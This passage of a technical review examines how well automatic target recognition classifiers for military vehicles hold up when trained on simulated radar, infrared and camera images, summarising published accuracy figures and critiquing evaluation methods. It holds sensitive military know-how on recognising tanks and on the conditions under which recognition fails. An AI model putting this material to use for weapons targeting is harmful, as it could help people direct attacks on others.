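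To measure the effect of the two advantages, Camus and colleagues built a harder version of the SAMPLE test. They used the unshifted measured images and added images of other T-72s and BMP-2s from the MSTAR collection. For a second test, they simulated a new training set with MOCEM, using one ready-made model per class from the internet, and tested on the 3,203 measured MSTAR images at 15°, which cover all azimuths. In both tests, they trained ResNet18 networks with Inkawhich and colleagues' techniques, first on centred images and then on images shifted at random by up to five pixels (about 1 m) in each direction. Random guessing would score 10% in both tests.

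| Technique | Original SAMPLE test | Harder SAMPLE test | Harder SAMPLE test, random shifts | MOCEM → MSTAR | MOCEM → MSTAR, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Label smoothing | 77.5% | 40.3% | 41.8% | 24.0% | 44.4% |
| Mixup | 80.1% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| Cosine loss | 75.7% | 38.5% | 40.3% | 22.4% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
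| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 46.9% | 56.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Noise, dropout, mixup | 90.3% | 49.2% | 47.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Noise, dropout, cosine loss | 89.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 20.0% | 27.7% |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 21.9% | 36.9% |

The combination that scored best on the original test fell from 91.1% to 47.9% on the harder version. Most of this loss probably comes from removing the alignment. About a quarter of the images in the harder test show the added vehicles. Even if the network got all of those wrong, an average of 47.9% means it scored only 64% on the original vehicles. Without alignment, it therefore lost at least 27 points on vehicles whose exact copies it had trained on.

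Noise and dropout raise accuracy in every column for networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images, but lower it for networks trained on MOCEM images. For example, when MOCEM-trained networks also use random shifts, adding noise and dropout lowers their accuracy on MSTAR from 43.1% to 30.0%. The added noise probably makes up for the weak speckle in SAMPLE's simulated images. MOCEM's simulated ground was about as bright as MSTAR's in this experiment, so there may have been less to correct. When each technique was added individually to random shifts, only adversarial training gave a clear gain in both of the harder tests.

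A direct comparison suggests that MOCEM's lower scores are not due to poor images. Camus and colleagues trained plain ResNet18 networks on 386 images from each simulator, covering the five vehicles that SAMPLE and MSTAR share, and tested them on the harder SAMPLE images. The SAMPLE-trained network scored 35.9% without random shifts and 49.6% with them, while the MOCEM-trained network scored 43.1% without them and 36.5% with them. Neither simulator was clearly better, although SAMPLE's models were exact copies of the vehicles in 60% of the test images.

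### Randomizing what the simulation cannot match

If engineers cannot know the ground, the noise or the vehicle's exact position, they can vary them so widely that the real values fall somewhere within the range. This approach, called domain randomization, comes from robotics. Camus and colleagues applied it to the MOCEM images. In each pass through the training set, their program draws new values for every image:

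1. It chooses a resolution between about 0.2 and 0.35 m, separately for range and cross-range.
2. It fills the ground with clutter of random brightness, between −20 and −5 dB (a 32-fold range in power), and with a random statistical distribution.
3. It adds receiver noise of random strength.
4. It finds the vehicle's brightest points, those above half the maximum amplitude, and deletes a random half of them.
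5. It shifts the vehicle by up to five pixels in each direction.

The network thus never sees the same image twice, and only features that survive all these changes help it lower its training error.

Adversarial training then makes each image even harder to classify. After the network classifies an image x, the program computes the gradient g, which measures how much the network's error changes with a small change in each pixel. The program then changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, giving x′ = x + ε·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and ε, here 2, sets the size of the change. The network trains on x′ with the correct label. Inkawhich and colleagues computed the change in 50 small steps, but Camus and colleagues found that a single step worked better and took much less time.

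The next table shows how accuracy on MSTAR rose with each added part. Training without domain randomization requires choosing a brightness for the simulated ground, so the first two rows give results for two choices. The −15 dB level is close to that of the real MSTAR ground.

| Training set-up | Ground at −15 dB | Ground at −20 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 23.5% | 19.3% |
| With random shifts | 43.1% | 25.5% |
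| With the other randomization | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| With adversarial training | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| With a larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| With ten networks averaged | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| With 20 shifted copies of each test image averaged | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Randomizing the scene and sensor added 7 points when the simulated ground was already right and 25 points when it was too dark, so its main benefit is that the engineer doesn't have to guess the ground correctly. Adversarial training added another 16 points.

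Accuracy averaged 75.3% but ranged from 95.9% for the 2S1 howitzer to 47.6% for the BRDM-2 scout car. Known faults in the vehicle models explain little of this variation. The D7 bulldozer's model was 30 cm too long and had its blade raised, while the real blade lay on the ground, but the networks still recognised 81.8% of the real D7 images. The ZIL-131 truck's model was 40 cm too long and lacked a bumper and a winch, and the networks recognised 65.6% of its real images. Camus and colleagues list no fault in the BRDM-2's model, although they had few photographs to check it against.

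Kim and colleagues randomize the darker and brighter parts of an image differently. Their method works on the image's histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness level:

1. Convert the amplitudes to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, which compresses the very bright points.
2. Fit three overlapping bell curves to the histogram. The two darker curves mostly represent shadow and ground, and the brightest represents the vehicle.
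3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the whole image.
4. Multiply the means of the two darker curves by a random factor between 0.4 and 1.6, and their widths by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. Leave the brightest curve alone.
5. Draw a new set of pixel values from the altered curves and assign them by rank, so that the darkest pixel in the noisy image gets the darkest new value, and so on.

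The vehicle's layout stays the same while its contrast with the ground changes. The segmentation is "soft" because no outline separates vehicle from ground, and dim parts of the vehicle change along with the ground. When Kim and colleagues drew a hard outline instead, ResNet18 scored only 75% to 78%, perhaps because the network learned the artificial edge that the outline left.

They tested the method on SAMPLE with eight networks, training at 14° to 16° and testing on measured images at 17°. Four of the networks appear below.

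| Network | No randomization | Noise only | Noise and random contrast | Full method without noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 52.5% | 61.8% | 90.3% | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| AM-CNN | 79.1% | 79.9% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| A-ConvNet | 55.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| VGG-11 | 39.7% | 63.8% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 87.5% |

Randomly changing the contrast of the whole image and adding noise gives most of the gain, 38 of the 42 points for ResNet18. This suggests that much of the gap on SAMPLE comes from brightness, which is plausible when the vehicle models are exact copies. The method might help less with ready-made vehicle models, which have errors in the vehicle itself, but Kim and colleagues did not test it with any.

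To test the method on new ground, SAMPLE's measured vehicles were pasted onto other clutter from the MSTAR programme. ResNet18 scored 93.5% with the method and 79.7% without it. The 79.7% is higher than the 52.5% it scored without the method on the original ground, but for the new test it had also trained on more images, at the same depression angles as the test images.

Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the … (SAMPLE) challenge problem*, made simulated and measured images more alike by removing speckle, reducing the number of brightness levels and transferring clutter. This improved the accuracy of a DenseNet trained without measured images, but every image must be processed the same way when the classifier is in use.

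### Better simulators

Since 2022, most of the accuracy gain on MSTAR has come from better simulated images. The table below gives the accuracy of networks trained only on simulated images and tested on the same 3,203 measured chips. All use ready-made vehicle models and ADASCA, which combines domain randomization with adversarial training.

| Simulated training images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
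| MOCEM, 2022 | 75.3% |
| MOCEM with a finer grid, 2025 | 80.6% |
| Salsa, 2025 | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together, 2025 | 87.9% |
| Salsa without reflections between vehicle and ground, 2026 | 77.9% |
| Salsa with flat ground, 2026 | 79.4% |
| Salsa with one of nine rough grounds, 2026 | 82.3–86.4% |
| Salsa with all nine grounds at random, 2026 | 86.5% |
| The same, with five networks averaged, 2026 | 87.0% |

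The finer grid accounts for echoes that fall between two pixel centres, which the 2022 version moved to the nearest pixel. Camus and colleagues credit the finer grid with the rise to 80.6%.

The comparison of MOCEM and Salsa used the same vehicle models, materials and training method, so the 5.8-point difference comes from how the two programs compute echoes. Their treatment of the ground may explain much of it. Perfectly flat ground acts as a mirror and forms a sharp corner with the vehicle's side, so the simulated echo from waves that bounce between the two is too strong and too narrowly directed. In the 2026 experiments, replacing the flat ground with bumpy soil raised Salsa's accuracy by up to 7 points. With flat ground, Salsa did about as well as MOCEM, which represents roughness with a simplified formula instead of an uneven surface. However, nobody has tested MOCEM on the same bumpy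 ground.

Classifiers did best when trained on simulated ground whose height varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, like moderately rough bare soil. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which ground to choose, but training on a random mix of all nine simulated grounds worked just as well. The wetness of the simulated soil made little difference.

To check whether varied ground makes networks more robust, Camus and colleagues also tested them on simulated images with new ground surfaces. Networks trained on one type of ground scored 93.0% on the same type and 3.7 points lower on other types. Networks trained on all nine types averaged 93.6%. This test can't replace one on measured images, because the simulated training and test images share Salsa's other errors. However, no public set of measured images includes these vehicles on nine known types of ground.

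Training on images from both simulators added only 1.6 points to Salsa's score, or about 50 more chips classified correctly. The two programs make different errors, so combining them is meant to make the network rely less on either. The combined set also contained more images, which could account for part of the gain.

Accuracy has not improved for every vehicle since 2022. The network trained on both simulators recognised about 90% of BRDM-2s, up from 47.6% in 2022, and 99% of D7s. But it recognised only 76.1% of T-72s, slightly fewer than the 77.2% in 2022. It labelled 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62, another tank of similar size and shape. If the two tanks count as one class, overall accuracy rises to 92.1%. Telling them apart probably requires details that are inaccurate in a ready-made model, such as the fuel barrels and the turret, both of which had errors in the models used in the 2022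 study.

### A fairer comparison with measured training data

The gap between 88% and 99% overstates the accuracy lost by training on simulated images, because the networks that scored 99% had trained on the same individual vehicles they were tested on. In the 2022 study, Camus and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on measured images of all ten classes but included only one of the three T-72s and one of the three BMP-2s. Average accuracy on the T-72s was 93.4% for the vehicle in the training set and 71.6% for the other two. For the BMP-2s, it was 80.5% and 67.7%.

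The network trained on simulated images from MOCEM scored 77.2% on all T-72s and 80.2% on all BMP-2s, better than the network trained on measured images did on vehicles it had not seen. However, only the simulated-data network used adversarial training, randomization and a larger design, and these might have improved the other network too. The result shows that simulated images can compete with measured images of a different vehicle, at least for these two classes, but not that they are better.

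These tests also leave out other changes in operating conditions. The simulated training images are at depression angles of 16° to 18°, the test images are at 15°, and the vehicles stand in the open on grassland. In principle, a simulator could fill the gaps in training angles that lowered accuracy so much on ATRNet-STAR, but none of these studies tested whether simulated images at 60° would improve accuracy on real images at 60°.

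### Did the researchers tune their methods on the test images?

A network's accuracy on simulated images is a very poor predictor of its accuracy on real ones. The networks that scored 20% on MSTAR had converged well on their MOCEM training data, with no sign of a problem during training. Developers therefore need measured images to choose techniques and settings. If they use the test images for this, the reported accuracy will be too high, and the method will no longer be fully independent of measured data.

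Kim and colleagues tried five noise strengths and kept the best. They also set the ranges for the histogram curves by comparing accuracies, and they don't describe a separate set of measured images for making these choices. Their 94.7% accuracy is therefore probably somewhat optimistic. The gains over untreated training are far too large to be explained by this tuning, but the 4-point lead over simple contrast changes is less certain.

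The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the work with MOCEM and Salsa. The researchers deliberately used a wide range of ground brightness, since nobody would know the true level. But they preferred the one-step version of adversarial training because it gave better results, and they compared simulators, grounds and ray densities on the same MSTAR chips over four years. Some of these choices hardly matter. For example, a random mixture of grounds performs as well as the best single ground, so there is no need to choose one.

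Camus and colleagues also ran a single-blind trial, in which the team that simulated the images and trained the networks had never seen the test data. Those data came from a different radar and showed different targets from different angles. Camus and colleagues report results similar to those on MSTAR. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on tuning to MSTAR, but they published no figures from the trial.

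### Adding a few measured images

Even a few measured images can help a great deal. *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training* (2020) reports results for a SAMPLE training set that was 99% simulated and 1% measured. In a set of SAMPLE's size, 1% is about ten images, or one per class. Accuracy was 89.6% with the simulated images unaltered, and over 95% after altering them to approximate the differences between simulation and measurement.

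Raeker, Hill and colleagues, in *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, trained networks first on simulated images and then on measured ones. One experiment tested networks on measured MSTAR images, taken at 15°, of the five vehicles that SAMPLE and MSTAR share. Training only on SAMPLE's simulated images gave 64.4% accuracy, training only on about 45 measured images at 17° gave 77.2%, and training on both gave 90.6%.

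Training first on simulated images of all ten MSTAR classes roughly halved the number of measured images needed. Simulated data plus 10% of the measured set gave the same accuracy as 20% of the measured set alone. The benefit shrank as the share of measured images grew. It was also slight when the simulated images showed five vehicles and the measured images showed five others, so most of the benefit seems to depend on simulating the same vehicles the network will have to recognise.

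Raeker and colleagues also tried freezing the early layers of the network after the first stage, so that the measured images could not change them. This helped slightly when only 5% to 10% of the measured set was available. With more measured images, training the whole network worked better.

These gains may be larger than an operator would see because, as in the standard MSTAR test, the measured training images show the same vehicles on the same ground as the test images. A few of them can therefore teach the network the vehicles' exact equipment and the local clutter, as well as what measured images look like. Such images are valuable even without simulated ones. With only 36 per class, Kim and colleagues' randomization method raised a ResNet18's accuracy on MSTAR at 15° from 81.5% to 92.8%. That is higher than any result from 21,600 simulated images, although Kim and colleagues' test left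 out the extra T-72s and BMP-2s.

Measured images can also train a generative network to make simulated images look more real. Camus and colleagues report that two earlier studies, one of them their own, reached almost 95% accuracy this way. But their own study found that such a network can't improve images of a class it wasn't trained on, so it doesn't help with a vehicle that has only been simulated.

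Mixing simulated and measured images has not always worked. Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, tried two natural ways of transferring what a network had learned from simulated images to a small measured set, and neither solved the problem. In such cases, it may be worth checking how closely the simulated images match the vehicles and viewing angles of the test, since Raeker and colleagues' gains were largest when the match was close.

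## Do classifiers for visible and infrared images degrade in the same way?

Classifiers for camera images also lose much of their accuracy when conditions change, but partly for different reasons. A target looks smaller in a camera image when it is farther away, while its size in a radar image stays the same. Time of day, season and weather also affect camera images more than radar images.

In most camera studies the software has to find the vehicle as well as name it, so researchers usually score it by mean average precision (mAP), as they do radar detectors, instead of accuracy. The lenient version of mAP requires at least 50% overlap between the predicted box and the true one, and the strict version averages the score over thresholds from 50% to 95%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

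### What changes a camera image of a vehicle

A vehicle of length W at distance R spans W/(Rθ) pixels, where θ is the angle that one pixel covers. If θ is 0.1 milliradians, a pixel covers 10 cm at 1 km. Seen from the side, a tank 7 m long and 2.3 m high covers about 70 by 23 pixels at 1 km, but only 14 by 5 at 5 km. Its area falls from about 1,600 pixels to about 65, close to Dudgeon's minimum for template matching.

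Haze multiplies contrast at distance R by e^(−σR), where σ depends on the air. If visibility is 10 km, meaning that contrast falls to 2% at that distance, a vehicle keeps 68% of its contrast at 1 km and 14% at 5 km. The length of a shadow in sunlight follows the same formula as a radar shadow, with the sun's elevation in place of the depression angle, so the image changes during the day even if neither the camera nor the vehicle moves. Snow can reverse the contrast, so a vehicle that was brighter than the surrounding soil becomes the darkest thing in the picture.

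Thermal infrared cameras mostly work in one of two bands. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, give these as mid-wave (about 3–5 µm) and long-wave (about 7–14 µm). By day, mid-wave images contain a substantial amount of reflected sunlight, while long-wave images show mostly emitted heat. For a small temperature difference ΔT between vehicle and ground, the relative difference in emitted brightness is approximately

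$$\frac{\Delta L}{L}\approx\frac{c_2}{\lambda T}\cdot\frac{\Delta T}{T},\qquad c_2=14{,}388\ \mu\text{m·K}$$

where λ is the wavelength and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 27 °C, each degree of difference changes the brightness by 1.6% at 10 µm and by 4% at 4 µm. When vehicle and ground have the same temperature, a situation called thermal crossover, this contrast disappears. Metal warms and cools faster than soil, so crossover typically happens in the morning and again in the evening.

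Engine heat can keep part of a vehicle visible through thermal crossover, but it also makes the vehicle's appearance depend on how recently someone drove it. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* that a colour photograph does not show engine heat or how the surroundings have warmed and cooled. The same road can be hotter than the cars on it in one infrared image and colder in another.

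The camera's processing adds more variation. Sensors record 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and most cameras compress this to 8 bits with a brightness scale that they adjust for every frame. A fire or a hot exhaust elsewhere in the picture can therefore change how bright a tank appears, even if the tank's temperature stays the same. Lenhard and colleagues note that undoing this step generally requires the camera's settings, which dataset publishers rarely provide.

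### Infrared recognition at longer range

The main public test of how range affects classifiers uses infrared videos from the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate (NVESD), distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates the recordings to 2006 and notes that vehicles beyond 2 km appear at low resolution. According to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), the set covers ten targets: seven military vehicles, one artillery piece, a pickup and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). A mid-wave camera filmed them by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 km in steps of 500 m. Each vehicle drove in a circle, so the videos show it from many sides at every distance.

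In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on four of these vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 km and tested them at the same distances and at 3.0 km. They started from YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector that finds and names objects in a single pass. Their modified version, YOLOatr, adds a part for small objects and uses different random changes to the training images. They also list earlier results by Cuellar and Mahalanobis (2021), whose detectors had to find vehicles but not name them. All scores are lenient mAP.

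| Detector and task | Training distances | Score at the same distances | Score at a longer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, four vehicle types | 1.0–2.5 km | 99.4% | 26.3% at 3.0 km |
| YOLOatr, four vehicle types | 1.0–2.5 km | 99.6% | 37.7% at 3.0 km |
| YOLOv3, finding only | 4.0–4.5 km | 95.9% | 3.5% at 5.0 km |
| Mask R-CNN, finding only | 4.0–4.5 km | 93.7% | 1.3% at 5.0 km |
| YOLOatr, finding only | 4.0–4.5 km | 99.6% | 73.3% at 5.0 km |

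YOLOatr thus loses 62 points at identifying vehicles when they are 500 m farther away. The vehicles' smaller size in the image explains little of this loss. A vehicle covers 31% fewer pixels at 3.0 km than at 2.5 km, but the training images already included a sixfold range of sizes. Safdar and colleagues also randomly rescaled the training images by up to 30%, which made some vehicles imaged at 2.5 km smaller than they would be at 3.0 km. The new background and the detail lost with real distance are more likely causes.

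The starting score is also too high. Safdar and colleagues' image counts fit a split in which the training and test images at matching distances come from the same one-minute videos. Keeping every fifth frame from eight videos of each of four vehicles gives 11,520 images, and the 8,064 training images and 2,304 test images are exactly 70% and 20% of that total. If the split is random, most test images have a neighbour in the training set taken a sixth of a second earlier or later, and a vehicle at 10 mph moves only 75 cm in that time. Near-duplicates inflate SOC-40 scores in the same way. A test on new videos at 1.0 to 2.5 km would give a better baseline, but Safdar and colleagues did not report one.

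The loss also varied widely between vehicles. At 3.0 km, YOLOatr scored 62.2% on the T-72 tank, 39.3% on the SUV and 16.3% on the pickup. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank is larger and has a stronger heat signature, which may be why it did best, but this does not explain the gap between the similarly sized SUV and pickup. The pickup's recall was 43.5% and its precision was 27.8%, so most of the detector's "pickup" labels were wrong.

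Classifying targets seems to fail at shorter distances than detecting them. TCRNet, which McIntosh and colleagues designed in 2020 to separate targets from clutter, scored 83% at 2.5 to 3.5 km after training at 1.0 to 2.0 km. Safdar and colleagues describe this in their text as a test of detecting vehicles only, but their comparison table lists it as recognition of ten classes.

Movement can make up for lost detail. MTINet, which Cuellar and Mahalanobis built to find moving vehicles in video, scored 95% at 5.0 km after training at 4.0 to 4.5 km, while YOLOv3 scored 3.5% at 5.0 km using single frames. This approach helps only with moving vehicles and does not identify them. Another option is to resize the image of every vehicle as if it were at a standard distance, as *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* does using 2 km. Resizing requires an estimate of the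 distance and cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

### Day, night and thermal crossover

At 5 km, night images in the NVESD set are easier for detectors than day images. Safdar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chen, Gross and colleagues in which a detector for four vehicle types scored 99.5% at night and 85.5% by day. YOLOatr scored 99.5% at night and 88.3% by day. Reflected sunlight and sun-warmed desert ground probably make the daytime images harder. These figures do not show how much accuracy a detector trained only on night images would lose by day, which would be more useful to an operator whose image library covers only day or only night.

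The ground's temperature depends on conditions over the preceding hours as well as on the current weather. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes drone flights over people hiding in vegetation. Surfaces kept the day's heat for several hours. An automated detector did best in the morning, finding 77%, 81% and 100% of the people on three flights. There were too few flights to separate the effect of the time of day from the effect of the hiding places.

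Lenhard and colleagues measured how thermal crossover affects the detection of small drones in the air. Their best detector missed more than 40% of the drones overall and a larger share under thermal crossover. A tank on soil is very different from a small drone against a building, and its engine gives off far more heat. No comparable measurement for military vehicles is public. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) reports that the NVESD set includes weather records and target temperatures. Researchers could use these to sort the images by contrast, but according to the survey, only those in NATO countries have access to the set.

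### Other places, heights and cameras

Eker and colleagues trained an infrared detector with a single class, "vehicle", on three datasets and tested it on drone images from two others, Kust4K and VTUAV. Most of the training images were taken from heights of 80 to 120 m. Kust4K looks much like the training images. The VTUAV images were taken from only 5 to 20 m, so the vehicles appear larger and from a different angle.

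On new images from the three training datasets, the detector reached a strict mAP of 63.3. It scored 50.8 on Kust4K and 25.6 on VTUAV, but the datasets differ in difficulty, so the drop from 63.3 is a misleading measure of the loss. A detector that also trained on real infrared images from the test dataset scored 67.5 on Kust4K and 52.3 on VTUAV. The mismatch therefore lowers mAP by about 17 points on Kust4K and 27 on VTUAV. The loss on VTUAV may be larger, since that dataset provided only 1,028 training images.

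Eker and colleagues then replaced the missing infrared images with colour photographs of the same places, which are much easier to obtain. They used the photographs unchanged, converted them to greyscale, or used a generative model to turn them into artificial infrared images.

| Images added from the test dataset's training part | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs | 57.1 | 30.1 |
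| Grey photographs | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared images | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Grey photographs and artificial infrared images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real infrared images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Grey photographs recover half of the loss on Kust4K and 30% on VTUAV, although they contain no heat information. That part of the loss must therefore come from the places, flying height and viewing angle rather than the infrared camera. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because real infrared images also show how vehicles and roads differ in temperature at that site. Inaccurate artificial images can do harm. One generative model sometimes moved the vehicles, so the original boxes no longer fitted, which lowered the score on both datasets by 4.5 points.

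Lenhard and colleagues found that the choice of training data affected drone detection more than the version or size of the detector did. Transfer between two datasets could also work well in one direction and badly in the other. They warn that on-screen timestamps, crosshairs and temperature scales can become shortcuts, much as grass does in MSTAR. A detector that relies on these markings could fail with a camera that does not add them.

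Models for satellite images show similar losses between regions. Earlier work, such as the WILDS benchmark (2021), mostly concerned classifiers, but Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, tested detectors on 16 kinds of object in images with 0.3 m resolution. They divided the images into tropical, dry and temperate zones. For each zone, they compared detectors trained there with detectors trained elsewhere, using the same test images for both so that one group did not face a harder test.

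The table shows the percentage of strict mAP lost when models are trained on zones other than the test zone. The first figure in each cell is for training on one other zone, and the second is for training on both other zones. GLIP and Grounding DINO are vision-language models, which learned to link image regions to text before Al-Emadi and colleagues trained them on satellite images.

| Detector | Tropical test images | Dry test images | Temperate test images |
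|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 47%, 36% | 20%, 13% | 56%, 47% |
| DINO | 49%, 38% | 17%, 16% | 49%, 40% |
| Grounding DINO | 42%, 33% | 7%, 12% | 46%, 29% |
| GLIP | 36%, 24% | 7%, 6% | 41%, 31% |

The small losses on dry-zone images probably reflect the amount of training data more than desert conditions. The dry zone has about 43,000 labelled training objects, against 117,000 in the tropical zone and 125,000 in the temperate one. A detector trained elsewhere thus had nearly three times as many examples as one trained on dry-zone images, which made up for some of the mismatch between zones. The same imbalance exaggerates the losses in the other two zones, because one of the two outside training sets for each is the small dry-zone set.

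The vision-language models lose less accuracy than the older detectors, but none of the scores is high. Grounding DINO, the best overall, scores about 13 out of 100 on tropical images when trained on tropical images and 7.5 when trained elsewhere. When Al-Emadi and colleagues trained on the tropical zone and tested on the dry one, the main source of error was assigning objects to the wrong class.

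These losses also occur in vision-language models used without further training. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) evaluates detectors that take class names as text. The best reached an F1 score of 0.53 on DIOR, a dataset of fairly simple aerial scenes. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Scores fell sharply on FAIR1M and xView, which contain crowded scenes and objects of very different sizes.

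Pretraining on satellite images has not solved the problem either. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight large models pretrained on such images, using 11 tasks with changes of place, time, scale, sensor or data source. The models did about 20% worse under changed conditions, regardless of their size or how they were trained. They were about as robust as general vision models and even models trained only on labelled images. *RSPDBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind usually change several factors at once, so the 20% drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

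Researchers can isolate a single factor by adding it artificially, as they do with noise in radar images. *REOBench* (2025) reports noticeable losses for large models under twelve such changes to high-resolution optical images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tests an infrared detector under artificial noise, blur, frost and snow, and averages two sets of its weights to make it more robust. An equal average scored 82.2 on clean images, compared with 65.5 and 77.6 for the separate sets, but it scored only 13.9 on images with artificial snow.

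Such gains may not carry over to real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against artificial changes gave little or no consistent benefit against real ones. Only larger training sets helped broadly, and even 1,000 times more data left most of the accuracy gap in place. Artificial snow drawn over an infrared image also omits the main physical effect of real snow, which is to change the temperature of the ground.

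### Training on simulated images

A camera simulator needs a vehicle model, as a radar simulator does, plus textures, lighting and a background. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used simulated camera images to train detectors for 15 military vehicles, including the Leopard, T-90 and BRDM-2. They rendered 150 images per class and tested the detectors on 449 real photographs from the web. They also trained some detectors on 8 or 24 real photographs per class. The "generated" images in the table come from FLUX, an image generator that they fine-tuned separately for each vehicle on those same few photographs. Scores are lenient mAP.

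| Training images | With 8 real photographs per class | With 24 real photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulated | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Simulated images alone gave a score of only 26.6. Adding eight real photographs per class, or 120 in all, raised it to 77.8. Simulated images are therefore a poor replacement for real photographs but a good supplement, and they help less as the number of real photographs grows. They added 15 points when there were 8 photographs per class and 5 points when there were 24. Fokkinga and colleagues also guided the generator with outlines of the vehicle models, which let them choose the viewpoint and raised the best scores to 82.7 and 89.3.

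The table leaves out a further 150 real photographs, ten per class, that Fokkinga and colleagues used to choose the best version of each detector. Even the detector trained only on simulated images therefore depended on some real ones. Most of the real photographs in these experiments are close-ups. The strict scores are only a few points below the lenient ones, so the boxes were accurate and most of the remaining errors were wrong names. Distant vehicles would be harder to find as well as to name.

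Networks trained only on simulated radar images reach 88% accuracy on MSTAR, far above 26.6, but this does not show that radar is easier to simulate. The radar networks were trained on about 2,160 simulated images per class, with heavy randomization and adversarial training. The MSTAR test images all show vehicles in open grassland, while web photographs vary in light, background, paint and distance. A fair comparison would need camera and radar images of the same vehicles in the same places, with equal effort spent on both simulators.

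Studies of aircraft detection suggest the same. *RarePlanes* (2020) combines real satellite images with 50,000 simulated ones containing about 630,000 labelled aircraft, to measure the value of simulation for overhead images. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that a gap remains between its simulated and real images. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Object Detection Results for Remote Sensing Images?* (2020), Liu, Liu and Luo randomly varied the size and background of simulated aircraft and used a generative network to make the images more realistic. Fine-tuning on a small number of real images then increased accuracy further.

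### Are the losses smaller than in radar?

Most of these camera tests show smaller losses, as a share of the original score, than the largest losses in radar. The infrared drone detector lost 25% of its achievable score on Kust4K and 51% on VTUAV, and the satellite detectors lost 6% to 56%, while Shaya's radar classifier lost 76% when the scene changed. But much of the cameras' apparent advantage may come from easier tasks. The drone detector only had to recognise vehicles in general, and the satellite detectors had 16 broad classes, while the radar classifier had to tell 40 types of vehicle apart. In the infrared range test, where it had to name four vehicles, YOLOatr lost 62%.

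Pretraining on photographs probably helps most with visible images, because they resemble what the networks have already seen. This is the most likely reason that eight real photographs per class were enough to reach a score of 62.9 on 15 similar vehicles. It may also explain why GLIP and Grounding DINO lost less accuracy than other detectors between climate zones, although they also differ in design and in their training on text. The evidence that pretraining on photographs helps with infrared images is weaker. Safdar and colleagues found that YOLOv5s did slightly better when trained from scratch than when started from weights learned on photographs. Eker and colleagues used a much stronger pretrained network and still lost half of the achievable score on VTUAV.

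None of these studies trained the same detector with and without photographs and compared how much accuracy each version lost under a changed condition. None changed the viewing angle while keeping the vehicles, place and camera the same, as ATRNet-STAR's depression split nearly does for radar. It is therefore still unclear whether classifiers lose less accuracy at a new angle with camera images than with radar, although the physics suggests that they should.

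For both infrared and radar classifiers, training images that match the test conditions help more than a better network. The largest gain came from training on real infrared images from the test dataset in Eker and colleagues' experiments, and from training on radar images taken at the test angle in Shaya's.

### Can civilian vehicles stand in for military ones?

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) uses a new military dataset called STORE to test detectors trained on civilian images. Its 3,316 images contain people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as the T-72 and BMP-1. Drones recorded part of the dataset in France, in mild weather with some rain. The rest shows snowy scenes in Norway from ground level. Because the dataset is not public, none of the detectors could have been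 pretrained on it.

The best detector, RT-DETR, had a lenient mAP of 29.3. Liezenga and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. This raised RT-DETR's score on the drone images from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on the ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9. The civilian data, which contained no tanks, therefore helped only on test images taken from a similar viewpoint.

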